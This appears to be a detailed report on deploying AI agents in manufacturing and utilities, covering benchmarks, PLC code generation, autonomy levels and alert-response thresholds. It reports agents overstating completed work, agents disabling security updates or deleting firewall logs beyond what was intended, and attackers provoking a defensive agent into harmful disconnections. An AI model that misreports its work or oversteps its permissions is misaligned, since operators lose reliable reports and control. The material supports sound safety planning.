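The typical failure probably comes from a rule that nobody wrote down. For example, everyone on the shop floor may know that white plastic must not follow black without a two-hour clean. If the optimiser doesn't contain that rule, the agent will offer a schedule that looks faster but ruins the first white batch. A planner would usually catch this, which makes scheduling a fairly safe place to start. A plant can test the agent by replaying last year's disruptions and comparing its schedules with the planners'.

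### Maintenance

AssetOpsBench tests maintenance agents on 141 tasks about chillers and air-handling units. Patel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, spent 18 months writing the tasks with reliability engineers, using 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. A supervising agent reads each request and calls on four specialist agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders. One task asks how much energy a chiller will use in a given week. The preceding power readings are all zero because the chiller was off, so an agent should answer that the data can't support a forecast, and it fails if it gives a plausible number instead.

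GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of the tasks. When the agents had to write a complete plan before starting, the best score was 46% and GPT-4.1 fell to 38%. The drop makes sense because the second step of an investigation usually depends on the result of the first. In an automatic analysis of 881 runs, the researchers also found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. This is worrying in a plant, because a pump that staff wrongly believe is repaired can be more dangerous than one they know is broken.

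A small change in design helped. When the specialist agents could ask the supervisor for clarification, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 59% to 66%. However, Llama 4 Maverick also marked the answers, so the improvement is partly a model's opinion of its own work. (The researchers chose it as the judge because it agreed with human experts better than GPT-4.1 did on a sample of tasks.)

These models are old now, and newer ones would very likely score higher. But some of the difficulty lies in the plant's records. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures on an enlarged benchmark of 467 tasks cluster where an agent has to count across documents, combine sources or work out how equipment is related. A plant could make such tasks easier for any model by recording, for example, which pump feeds which tank. *PHMForge* (2026)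 adds that engineers rarely name the tool that would answer their question, so an agent has to find the right tool as well as use it. A test that doesn't separate these skills can't show whether the agent misunderstood the machine or the tool's input format.

An agent can also build a predictive model instead of answering questions itself. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents data from a set of machines and two hours to write a program that would predict faults, wear or remaining life. They then ran each program on machines or operating conditions that the agent had never seen. Plants use such models in the same way, because the next bearing is always a new one. The researchers scored each program by how much of a simple, untuned baseline's error it removed:

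score = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

Here E is the program's error and B is the baseline's, so a score of 50 means the program's error is half the baseline's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 43 over 24 public datasets, covering equipment from batteries to wind turbines. Conventional automated model-building software scored less than half as much. On four of the datasets, the researchers also implemented 30 versions of published methods, and only six of them beat Astra's design.

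Five of Astra's 58 programs (8.6%) predicted worse than the baseline, and the scoring formula gives each of these a zero, however bad its predictions were. When the researchers let scores fall as low as −100, Astra's average dropped to about 34. Two runs of the same agent could also differ by more than 30 points on a single dataset. A plant should therefore have the agent build several models and test them on machines whose data it has held back. Building several is practical because Astra's average run took about half an hour of active time.

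A plant that can't send its data outside has a harder choice, because Qwen3.6, which is small enough to run on local computers, delivered no working program in 29% of its runs and a program worse than the baseline in another 28%. These scores also don't measure money or downtime. For example, predicting bearing failures more accurately saves nothing if the plant replaces all its bearings every spring anyway.

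### Quality inspection

Cameras already inspect many products. A machine-vision model, trained on pictures of good and faulty parts, labels each new part, and a fixed program diverts the faulty ones. This older form of machine learning suits long production runs because the plant can spread the cost of training over many parts. Workshops that make small batches to order often have too few similar pictures to train on, as McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*.

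After the inspection camera rejects parts, an agent could compare them with records of machines, materials and shifts. It might suggest, for example, that most of the cracked housings came from one mould after its last repair. There are few published measurements of how well agents do this, so a plant would have to make its own.

False rejections are the main risk. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 parts are faulty, and the camera catches 95 of them but also rejects 2% of the good ones. It then rejects 95 faulty parts and 198 good ones, so about two-thirds of the rejected parts are good. An agent that looks for the causes of faults in those rejects may find a pattern in the lighting rather than in the moulds, and recommend an unnecessary repair. Someone should re-inspect a sample of the rejects by hand before the agent analyses them, and also a sample of the accepted parts, which include the faulty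 ones the camera missed.

### Writing PLC code

An agent that writes PLC code drafts a program from a written description and sends it to a compiler. The compiler translates the program into a form the PLC can run, or rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language. The agent then uses the error messages to correct its draft.

A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave eight models 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language, and checked each program's outputs against those of a hidden reference program after every scan. Across all models and four ways of generating the code, 84.0% of attempts compiled but only 72.1% ran correctly. GPT-5.5 did best when the models wrote programs directly. Of its programs, 96.7% compiled and 84.4% ran correctly, so about one in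 eight compiled but failed when run.

In one task, each of four outputs in a row had to take its neighbour's previous value. GPT-4o's program updated the first output before the second had copied the old value, so the new value spread through the whole row at once. The outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset hid the mistake, and the program finished with the right answer. Whether this matters depends on what receives the outputs. A heavy valve would barely move in two scans, but another program might count the false signal as a real event.

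Brief errors like this are easy to miss. When the researchers rechecked 157 failed programs by looking only at the final outputs, 98 of them passed. Checking every fifth scan still missed 34 of the failures. The most common faults were wrongly updated outputs, arithmetic or boundary errors, and mistakes in timing or the order of steps.

Formal verification can catch some faults that tests miss. It checks mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property in every state it can reach, for example that the inlet and outlet valves are never open together. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes several agents that feed the results of such checks back to the model so that it can repair its code. But the method covers only the properties that someone specified, so a proof about the two valves would not reveal a timer that starts late. Scan-by-scan testing covers only the situations that the testers thought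 to include, so a plant needs both methods.

An agent's own checks are a poor substitute for independent ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues rebuilt the SemaPLC agent with GPT-4o, and its checks accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the scan-by-scan test. The checks also rejected 42 programs that passed it. The researchers had more success with their own method, in which a model writes tests, then writes five versions of the program and keeps the one that does best. This raised the average share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. But the same model writes the tests and the code, so if it misreads the requirement, it may make the same mistake in both.

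The tasks were also short, with a median of 29 lines in the reference program. When the reference program had more than 80 lines, fewer than half of the directly written programs ran correctly. Control programs in real plants can be far longer. For now, an agent seems best suited to drafting small blocks of code and proposing tests, while an engineer reads the result and tries it on a spare controller, because a missed mistake will repeat on every scan until somebody notices it.

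### Adjusting set points

A set point is the value a controller tries to hold, such as a temperature or a level. The best-documented case of AI in this kind of control is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials (formerly part of JSR). The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Conventional controllers hadn't managed this, so the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

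The automation company Yokogawa replaced the manual adjustments with reinforcement learning. The system is an agent, but it contains no language model and does only one job. It positions the valves itself, which goes further than adjusting set points. It was trained on a simulator built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that for the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the plant's separate protection equipment still active.

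The first trial, which Yokogawa (2022) announced in March, ran for 35 days without a break. A year later, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after nearly a year of further use, through temperature changes of about 40°C between seasons. They reported that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager said at a Yokogawa conference that the model had caused no problems.

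This record is far longer than that of any agent above, but it comes from the seller and a satisfied customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 40% covers only the steam the plant used to maintain the level in this column, not the plant's total. It also compares one period with another, so changes in feedstock or equipment could account for part of it. The basic result is still convincing because the system has kept working for years in a plant that could have switched it off at any time.

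The companies' accounts differ slightly on how much upkeep the model needed. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model remained usable after changes to the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* mentions a new version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but a buyer should ask how often engineers had to retrain the model, because the cost should include that work.

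Such a controller is most likely to fail because the simulator differs from the real plant, so an action that worked well in simulation can be wrong in the plant. Operators may find such an error hard to spot. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The moves turned out to be good, but bad ones might have looked just as strange. The operators had been making adjustments every 15 minutes, so a language model would probably be fast enough to do the same job, but no language model seems to have a comparable public record.

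### Directing robots

A language-model agent would normally direct a robot by choosing from a list of skills, such as picking up a part or moving it to the next station, while the robot's controller works out the motion. Agents are attractive because engineers have to reprogram a conventional robot when the product changes, whereas an agent might work from a new instruction in words.

The clearest figures come from a test of agents for industrial automation in general. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) combines language models with digital twins, which are software copies of equipment that track its current state. GPT-4o was right on 81% of the 100 test points. It scored 100% where a standard procedure applied and 41% where something unexpected had happened.

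The 41% is the more important figure, since a fixed program could also have followed the standard procedures. Training GPT-4o further on examples raised its overall score to 100%, but if the examples resembled the test, its events were no longer very unexpected. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may cope much better with surprises. A plant would need to test them, first in a simulator, on events that neither the agent nor its developers had seen, such as a part that arrives upside down. People who work near the robot also need protection that doesn't depend on the agent, and machinery law applies whichever program chooses the robot's next move.

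### What AI did to productivity in US factories

A good result on one task doesn't guarantee a more productive factory. The best evidence on whole factories comes from McElheran and colleagues, who worked with the US Census Bureau. Their main source is a compulsory government survey for 2021, which asked managers whether their plants used AI in production scheduling, quality control, maintenance and three other functions. About 23% of plants used some form of AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and linked it to each plant's output, staff and equipment.

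Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation (a standard measure of how much plants differ) in the index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment. The comparison adjusts for differences in size, industry, other software and management. It may still make AI's effect look better than it is, because well-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI.

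To deal with this, the researchers compared plants whose managers said a lack of AI expertise held them back with plants whose managers did not. If such expertise affects productivity only by making AI easier to use, this comparison can isolate the effect of AI. It gave an estimated productivity loss of about 44%. The estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3% of plants that would not have used much AI without the expertise, and many of these had little digital data to train it on. It also depends on the assumption about expertise, which nobody can fully test. A separate comparison that followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 found a loss of around 2%. It is therefore clearer that AI lowered productivity at first than by how much.

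Firms that used more AI in 2017 later saw faster growth in employment, sales and labour productivity by 2021. Employment at these firms grew by 0.8% for a typical step up in AI use, while it fell by 1.5% in manufacturing as a whole. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. But the growth figures include only firms that survived, and the survey doesn't record when each one adopted AI, so the study can't show how long the dip lasts or whether later growth made up for the early losses.

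The early losses came at least partly from real disruption. As McElheran put it in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, "AI isn't plug-and-play". Stocks of half-finished goods rose, plants bought more robots and the number of workers fell. Older plants lost the most, and they also gave up useful management habits, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline staff. The researchers estimate that giving up these habits could alone explain about half of the older plants' loss. This part of the loss is also the easiest to avoid, because a plant can install an agent and still hold those reviews.

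All this evidence predates the spread of language models, so it doesn't measure the effects of agents. Agents might cause a smaller dip because staff can instruct them in plain language, or a larger one because somebody has to supervise them. A plant should at least budget for a bad first year.

### When a faster line makes less

Factories often measure a production line by its overall equipment effectiveness (OEE):

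OEE = availability × performance × quality

Availability is the share of planned time in which the line runs. Performance is the line's actual speed while running, as a share of its ideal speed. Quality is the share of parts that are good the first time. The score is the product of the three, so a line with values of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.97 scores 74.2%.

Suppose an agent raises performance to 0.95 by running the machines faster, and quality falls to 0.93 because the parts have less time to cool. OEE rises to 75.1%. If the faster pace also causes jams that reduce availability by two percentage points, OEE drops to 73.3%, which is below its starting value. The table shows the effect on a line that could make 8,000 parts in a week if it never stopped, slowed down or made a defective part.

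| | Availability | Performance | Quality | OEE | Good parts | Scrapped parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 74.2% | 5,936 | 184 |
| Faster, no extra stoppages | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 75.1% | 6,008 | 452 |
| Faster, with extra stoppages | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 73.3% | 5,866 | 442 |

An agent judged on speed alone would look successful in both cases. OEE corrects this but can still mislead. In the middle row, the line makes about 70 more good parts a week and scraps about 270 more. The extra output pays for the extra scrap only if each good part earns almost four times what a scrapped one costs. OEE also ignores energy, wear and the time an engineer now spends every morning checking on the agent. And if the next machine can't keep up, the extra parts pile up in front of it.

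### What a fair trial would measure

The main result of a trial should be the number of good parts that leave the factory per planned hour, for the same mix of products. The plant should also record scrap, rework, energy, stoppages and the hours staff spend on the agent, including time spent correcting it. It should count how often operators overrode the agent and how often the agent triggered a limit or protection device, because an agent can improve average results and still cause a rare, serious failure.

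A before-and-after comparison is weak because other changes in the factory could explain the gain. Switching the agent on and off in randomly chosen weeks would be better, leaving out data from the first hours after each switch while the process settles. A company with several similar lines could instead introduce the agent on them in random order. In the weeks without the agent, the line should use the best conventional method available, since an agent may beat a neglected controller that an engineer could have retuned in an afternoon.

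Small gains take a long time to prove. Suppose a line's weekly OEE has a standard deviation of three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.9-point gain in the middle row of the table at the usual 5% significance level, the plant would need about 175 weeks with the agent and as many without it. A five-point gain would need only six or seven weeks of each. A supplier who claims a one-point improvement after a month's trial is therefore probably reporting chance variation. Daily data, several lines or a steadier measure such as steam per tonne would shorten the trial.

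The trial also has to last long enough to include a change of product, a maintenance shutdown and, where the weather matters, a summer and a winter. The Yokkaichi column has operated under these conditions, but without a comparison group. A short trial may also lead the plant to reject a good agent if performance dips at first. The plant should decide in advance how long it will wait and how large a loss it will accept.

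### The tenfold drone target

The NIST manufacturing centre's drone project aims to increase "production capabilities" for civilian and military drones tenfold in two years, a much larger goal than a few points of OEE. NIST's announcement gives no starting figure and doesn't specify whether "production capabilities" means drones built or the number a factory could build if it had the orders and parts.

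US drone production may grow tenfold without help from AI. A Pentagon official says in AviationPros' *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones* that the country is "starting from basically zero". Vector Defense, a Utah company, makes a few hundred small military drones a month and is expanding to thousands after winning another Pentagon contract in September 2026. The Pentagon aims to buy about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027. Private investors have put more than $60 billion into US companies that make uncrewed vehicles and related equipment since the start of 2025, and more than 80 companies have announced new or larger factories.

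Running existing lines better can provide only a small part of a tenfold increase in output. Raising a line's OEE from 74.2% to 100% would yield only 1.35 times as many good drones, and even a poor line at 40% could make at most 2.5 times as many. The rest has to come from more lines, longer hours or a faster way of building each drone.

Suppose a company goes from making 300 drones a month to 3,000. It has expanded from one line to four and from one shift to two, and its AI agents have raised each line's hourly output by 25%. Together, these changes give the tenfold increase (4 × 2 × 1.25 = 10). Without the agents, the company would still make 2,400 drones a month, so the agents added 600. That would be an excellent result for AI, but much smaller than a tenfold increase.

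AI could do more if it changed the product or the process. An agent might help design a drone with half as many parts, or prepare robots for a new model in a day instead of a month. These changes would raise the line's ideal speed, so OEE would not capture the gain, but the number of good drones per hour of labour would. They would not fix a shortage of parts. According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ lao vào cuộc đua UAV giá rẻ*, a Vietnamese report on the same industry, assembly isn't the hardest step for US makers, and China dominates the supply of many key components.

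Another Genesis Mission project has produced a similar claim. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* reports that a US nuclear security agency built a test aircraft at about one-fifteenth of the usual cost and in one-seventh of the time. The agency used AI, two supercomputers and 3D printing together, and compared one prototype with a conventionally built system, so the result doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

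The drone centre could avoid the problem by planning for it now. It could publish each factory's starting output, then introduce the agents at different factories in random order while all of them receive the same orders, equipment and parts. The gain from AI would be the difference in good drones per hour of labour between factories that have the agents and those still waiting for them. Two years may be too short to show a gain if the early dip is deep. But McElheran and colleagues found smaller losses among young firms and those expanding into new markets, and many American drone makers are both.

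## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

After choosing a task for an agent, a utility or factory has to decide how much of it the agent may do alone. Under advisory authority, the agent may only recommend actions, and a person carries them out. Under approval authority, the agent may carry out an action after a person approves it. A pre-authorised action is one the agent may take immediately, within limits that people set beforehand.

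Each action has its own level, so one agent can have all three. The water utility's agent suspended the contractor's account at 2:40 a.m. without asking anyone, but it could only advise the duty engineer to check the controller.

The labels can mislead. An agent that closes alerts is taking pre-authorised actions, even if its supplier calls it an assistant, because people rarely look at a closed alert again. An agent that asks the duty engineer to approve an action, but goes ahead if nobody replies within ten minutes, is also taking a pre-authorised action. At 3 a.m. the engineer may well sleep through the request. The utility should therefore decide, for each action, what happens when nobody answers.

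### Sorting the actions

Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), including ASD's ACSC, jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A plant also has to consider how long the decision can wait, because a shortage of time is the main reason to let an agent act without asking.

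Reversibility is easy to misjudge because undoing a command may not undo its effect. An operator can lower a chlorine dose in a second but can't remove the chlorine that has already reached people's taps. The table below therefore covers physical effects as well as commands. The last column is a judgement for a typical site.

| Action | Harm if it was needless | Can people undo it? | How long it can wait | Authority |
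|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: suspend a contractor's account when no job is scheduled | A contractor can't log in | Yes, in minutes | Minutes | Pre-authorised |
| Utility: disconnect an engineering workstation from the controllers | Nobody can reprogram the controllers for a while | Yes, in minutes | Minutes | Pre-authorised, once engineers have checked that the process runs without it |
| Utility: disconnect a pumping station | Operators lose sight of the tank, and the town may run short | The connection yes, the shortage no | Minutes to hours, depending on the tank | Approval |
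| Utility: change the chlorine dose | People may fall ill | No | Minutes to hours | Advisory |
| Factory: send suspect parts for re-inspection | Good parts wait | Yes | Seconds | Pre-authorised, up to an hourly limit |
| Factory: change tomorrow's schedule | An order is late | Yes, until work starts | Hours | Approval |
| Factory: adjust a set point within a tested range | Some scrap or wasted energy | The setting yes, the scrap no | Minutes | Approval, then pre-authorised after a long trial |
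| Factory: load new code into a PLC | Damaged equipment or an injury | The code yes, the damage no | Days | Advisory |
| Factory: restart a robot that has stopped | Injury to someone beside it | No | Minutes | Advisory, after a person has looked |

A schedule change does little harm but still needs approval, because the planner loses nothing by looking at it first. Re-inspection does not need approval, because it may happen hundreds of times a shift. The set-point row follows the Yokkaichi chemical plant, where the system only made recommendations at first. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly advise organisations to increase an agent's independence in steps and reduce it after failures.

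At the water utility, blocking the controller's connection would have cut off the operators' readings along with the intruder. Disconnecting only the workstation, as in the workstation row, would stop the intruder's traffic and keep the readings on, provided that they travel by another route. An engineer can check the route during normal operations and then pre-authorise the action. Much of the work of setting an agent's authority is finding smaller actions like this one.

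Some decisions are both urgent and dangerous, for example when an intruder is already raising the chlorine dose. A person may respond too late and a language model may be wrong, so none of the three levels is good enough. The plant needs separate protection equipment that reacts to the chlorine level, whoever sent the command.

### The case for letting agents act

NIST wants its infrastructure centre's agents to detect and remedy threats at "ultra-high speed". In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, cites the company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after first infecting a system. The argument for speed is strongest at night, when waking the duty engineer and explaining the problem may take longer than that.

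A rule that people must approve every action puts small operators at the most risk. Florian Roth argues that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets, Help Net Security reports. Agents are cheap enough for attackers to examine every target closely. A small-town water utility may now get the attention once reserved for a large power company, but it still can't afford a security analyst on the night shift. If its agent has to wait for approval, an intruder who gets in overnight can keep working until staff arrive in the morning.

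The British government also wants faster defence. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans agents that find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages these agents defending systems without necessarily needing human intervention.

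Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the government's Cyber Shield plan requires AI reliable and explainable enough to trust on live systems, and agents that stay under each organisation's control. Nobody has yet shown that such agents exist for industrial sites, so the plan is better evidence of the government's aims than of what a utility can safely install.

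### The case for making them ask

In guidance released on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026), the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They say a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the matter to a person.

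Their main reason is that agents can follow an instruction in ways nobody intended. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners say an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Acting faster would not have helped in either case, and it would have left people less time to notice.

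The joint OT guidance of December 2025 is stricter about the process itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. They advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls OT without a person involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They also warn that false alarms can stop a plant unnecessarily and distract its operators, who may then make mistakes.

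Attackers have less reason to worry about what their agents do without asking. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker whose agent crashes a server may simply try another, but a defender whose agent does the same has caused an outage and has to explain it.

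Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs qualifies this comparison in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. He points out that an attacker whose agent leaves evidence may go to prison, whereas a defender whose agent breaks a connection faces an outage review, discipline or a lawsuit. This is fair for offices but understates the risk in a plant, where the defender's mistake could injure someone. His proposed remedy suits both settings. He would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with a clear owner for each system and a tested way to undo each change, and keep human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects.

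The need for speed has probably grown since the agencies wrote their guidance. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. By the end of November, CISA had responded to numerous intrusions that used agents, although it did not say how many. But better attackers don't make a defender's agent any more reliable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC still expects agents to become the best defence eventually, and tells organisations to attend to basic security while agent-based defence programmes mature.

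### Where the official positions conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when particular actions are considered. All of these positions seem compatible with an agent that suspends a contractor's account at night, and none supports letting a language model choose the chlorine dose. The positions also differ in purpose and scope. NIST has set a goal for two years of research, while the Five Eyes agencies are advising organisations on what to do until evaluation methods and standards mature. The agencies' guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to the joint OT guidance for governance in plants.

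They do conflict over defensive actions that are both urgent and disruptive. For example, the Five Eyes agencies want a person to check system resets, but restarting an infected server is an ordinary way to remedy an attack. An agent can't restart the server at "ultra-high speed" and also wait for approval.

It is less clear what an agent may do without asking at pumping stations. The joint OT guidance lists autonomous defence of OT as an example of AI at the business levels, but it would limit AI's active control of OT. It doesn't specify whether blocking a controller's traffic counts as active control. A utility should assume that it does, because operators can't control the process if the block cuts off their readings and commands.

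When the Five Eyes agencies say "non-sensitive", they probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and require approval for anything more. Read literally, the term would stop an agent from even helping to compile a list of devices, because CISA and ASD's ACSC treat network diagrams and asset inventories as highly valuable to attackers. The agencies are unlikely to intend that, since they also give detailed advice on approving an agent's high-impact actions. An operator who relies on the less literal reading should write down why.

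A utility can also save time without giving an agent any authority, by authorising staff in advance to contain an incident. CISA's November bulletin advises organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. If most of the hour's delay is spent finding a manager who can approve the action, giving the duty operator this authority would remove most of it. Doing so would also produce the list of tested actions that an agent would need later, and a utility that can't agree on that list for its own staff is not ready to write one for an agent.

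According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC has published a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest actions first, which often involve advising a person. Chismon wants more research on how to prove that a "low-risk" action is low-risk. He suggests, for instance, that AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, so blocking any other route would not cut off someone who needs it. In a plant, those logs would have to cover at least a year, because a specialist may connect only during the annual shutdown.

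### Why most alerts are false

An agent that acts on an alert needs a good estimate of how likely the alert is to be real. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real events. The comparison matters because attacks are so rare among ordinary activity that even an accurate intrusion detector raises mostly false alarms, as the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson explained in 2000.

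Suppose that a network carries 100,000 sessions a day, of which one is malicious. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It then raises about 100 false alerts a day and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The probability that an alert is real is:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

If an agent disconnected a machine after every alert, it would disconnect about 100 harmless sessions' machines for each real intruder.

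Now suppose that the agent investigates each alert first. It dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones. About one false alert a day remains, along with 0.94 real ones:

0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 1.00) ≈ 48%

If a person needs ten minutes to review an alert, reviewing the original 101 would take almost 17 hours a day, while reviewing the remaining two would take 20 minutes. The agent therefore makes it practical for a person to approve each response, which is a good reason to use one even if it never acts alone.

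However, the agent also dismisses 5% of the real alerts, so the detector and agent together miss about six attacks in 100, compared with one for the detector alone. At one attack a day, the agent closes the alert for a real attack about every 20 days. Checking a sample of closed alerts would reveal these errors slowly. Rechecking 20 a day at random, a reviewer would expect to find one real attack in about 100 days.

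The 48% also depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the agent can dismiss 99% of the detector's false alarms. If it reads the same log as the detector, it may make the same mistakes, so it needs other evidence, such as the maintenance schedule. The second is that there is a malicious session every day, which would be a lot for a small utility. With one every ten days, only about 9% of the alerts that the agent keeps would be real, and with one a month, about 3%. A supplier's figures from a busy corporate network may therefore be of little use to a quiet waterworks, even if the agent performs equally well at both.

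### When to act before review

Suppose that an agent has an alert and can either act now or wait for a person. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the damage avoided by not waiting, and C the cost of acting needlessly until someone reverses the action. If the attack is real, acting now saves D. If it isn't, acting now costs C. On average, it is better to act now if:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

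This is the same as requiring p to be greater than C ÷ (C + D). The ordinary cost of containing a real attack doesn't appear because a reviewer would have ordered the same containment a little later.

If waiting during a real attack would allow $500,000 of damage, and a needless action costs $50,000, the agent should act when the alert has more than a 9% chance of being real. If a needless action costs $5 million, perhaps because it halts production for days, the threshold rises to 91%. An alert with a 48% chance of being real therefore justifies the cheaper action but not the more expensive one. Either action saves an average of $242,000 by stopping real attacks, but the average loss from false alarms is $26,000 for the cheaper action and about $2.6 million for the more expensive one.

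The detector's original alerts, at 1%, justify neither action. The alerts at the utility with one attack every ten days don't either, because they fall just below the lower threshold.

More evidence can change the decision. Suppose somebody phones the contractor, who denies being logged in. If contractors would say this in 90% of real intrusions but only 5% of false alarms (for example, when a colleague has borrowed the account), the denial raises p from 48% to about 94%, which is above even the higher threshold. A two-minute phone call is usually worth the wait before an action that could cost $5 million.

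Faster review weakens the case for pre-authorised shutdowns more than the case for pre-authorised account suspensions. If a person can look at an alert within five minutes instead of an hour, waiting allows less damage, so D falls. For a suspended account, C also falls because the reviewer can restore access sooner, so the threshold may hardly move. But if an abrupt shutdown immediately ruins a batch of chemicals, a quick reviewer can't save it, so C stays high and the threshold rises.

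The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer would have approved a needless action anyway, waiting for approval doesn't prevent it, which strengthens the case for acting first. But if the agent acts first and the reviewer fails to reverse a needless action, that action does more harm.

It also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 48 of every 100 alerts rated at 48% are real. A language model's stated confidence of 90% may not be calibrated, so the operator has to compare the model's estimates with what actually happened. A utility that has few real attacks will have few cases to compare.

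D and C are estimates as well. If the people who run a process can say only that a needless action would cost between $50,000 and $5 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. They should use the high figure until they know more. The rule should not cover actions that could injure anyone, however high p is, because a utility should not let an agent weigh a chance of poisoning people against $500,000 of damage to its computers.

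### How an attacker could exploit the rule

An attacker who knows what triggers the agent may be able to make it do the damage. Suppose a utility has pre-authorised its agent to disconnect a pumping station when an attack looks likely enough. An attacker wants to cut off the operators' readings from the station. They can't control the pumps, but they have hijacked a laptop and use it to send a burst of failed logins and suspicious commands. The agent correctly concludes that somebody is attacking and disconnects the station, so the operators lose their readings.

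In this case p was close to 100%, so better detection would not have helped. The mistake was in D. The attacker could not reach the pumps, so disconnecting the station prevented no damage. The agent should estimate the probability that its action will prevent the damage, which can be much lower than the probability that an attack is under way.

The attacker can also repeat the trick. Disconnecting one pumping station may do little harm if a second station can supply the same district, but disconnecting both could leave the district without water. An agent that used the same C each time would disconnect both. The utility should therefore limit how many stations the agent may disconnect without asking, for example to one. This would also limit the damage from the agent's own mistakes. An attacker might use up the limit with a decoy attack before starting the real one, so the agent should call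 a person as soon as it reaches the limit and keep sending recommendations.

Accounts need similar protection. If the agent suspends an account after repeated failed logins, an attacker can lock out the duty engineer by deliberately entering wrong passwords. The utility should exclude emergency accounts from pre-authorised suspension and protect them in other ways.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoys because attackers' agents currently favour speed over stealth and are likely to run into them, Help Net Security reports. Contact with a decoy greatly raises p. But an attacker who recognises the decoy can touch it on purpose to provoke a response, so contact should trigger only an action that would barely disrupt the plant, such as suspending the contractor account that touched it.

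## Preventing a wrong command from causing physical harm

An agent that can change a running plant will eventually send a wrong command. Suppose it adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat. The hotter the mixture gets, the faster it reacts and the more heat it gives off. Cooling water normally carries the heat away, but above a certain temperature the reaction gives off heat faster than the water can remove it, and the reactor can burst. Engineers install separate equipment to stop the reaction if the reactor's ordinary controller fails, however good that controller is. The same equipment can stop the reaction if an agent makes a mistake.

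### Hazards, safe states and safety integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the hot mixture under pressure. A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard is under control. In this reactor's safe state, the feed valve is shut and the cooling water runs at full flow. A safety instrumented system takes the reactor to that state using its own thermometer, controller and valves. It acts only when the temperature reaches a limit, say 95°C. It then shuts off the feed and opens the cooling fully, whatever commands the ordinary controller sends.

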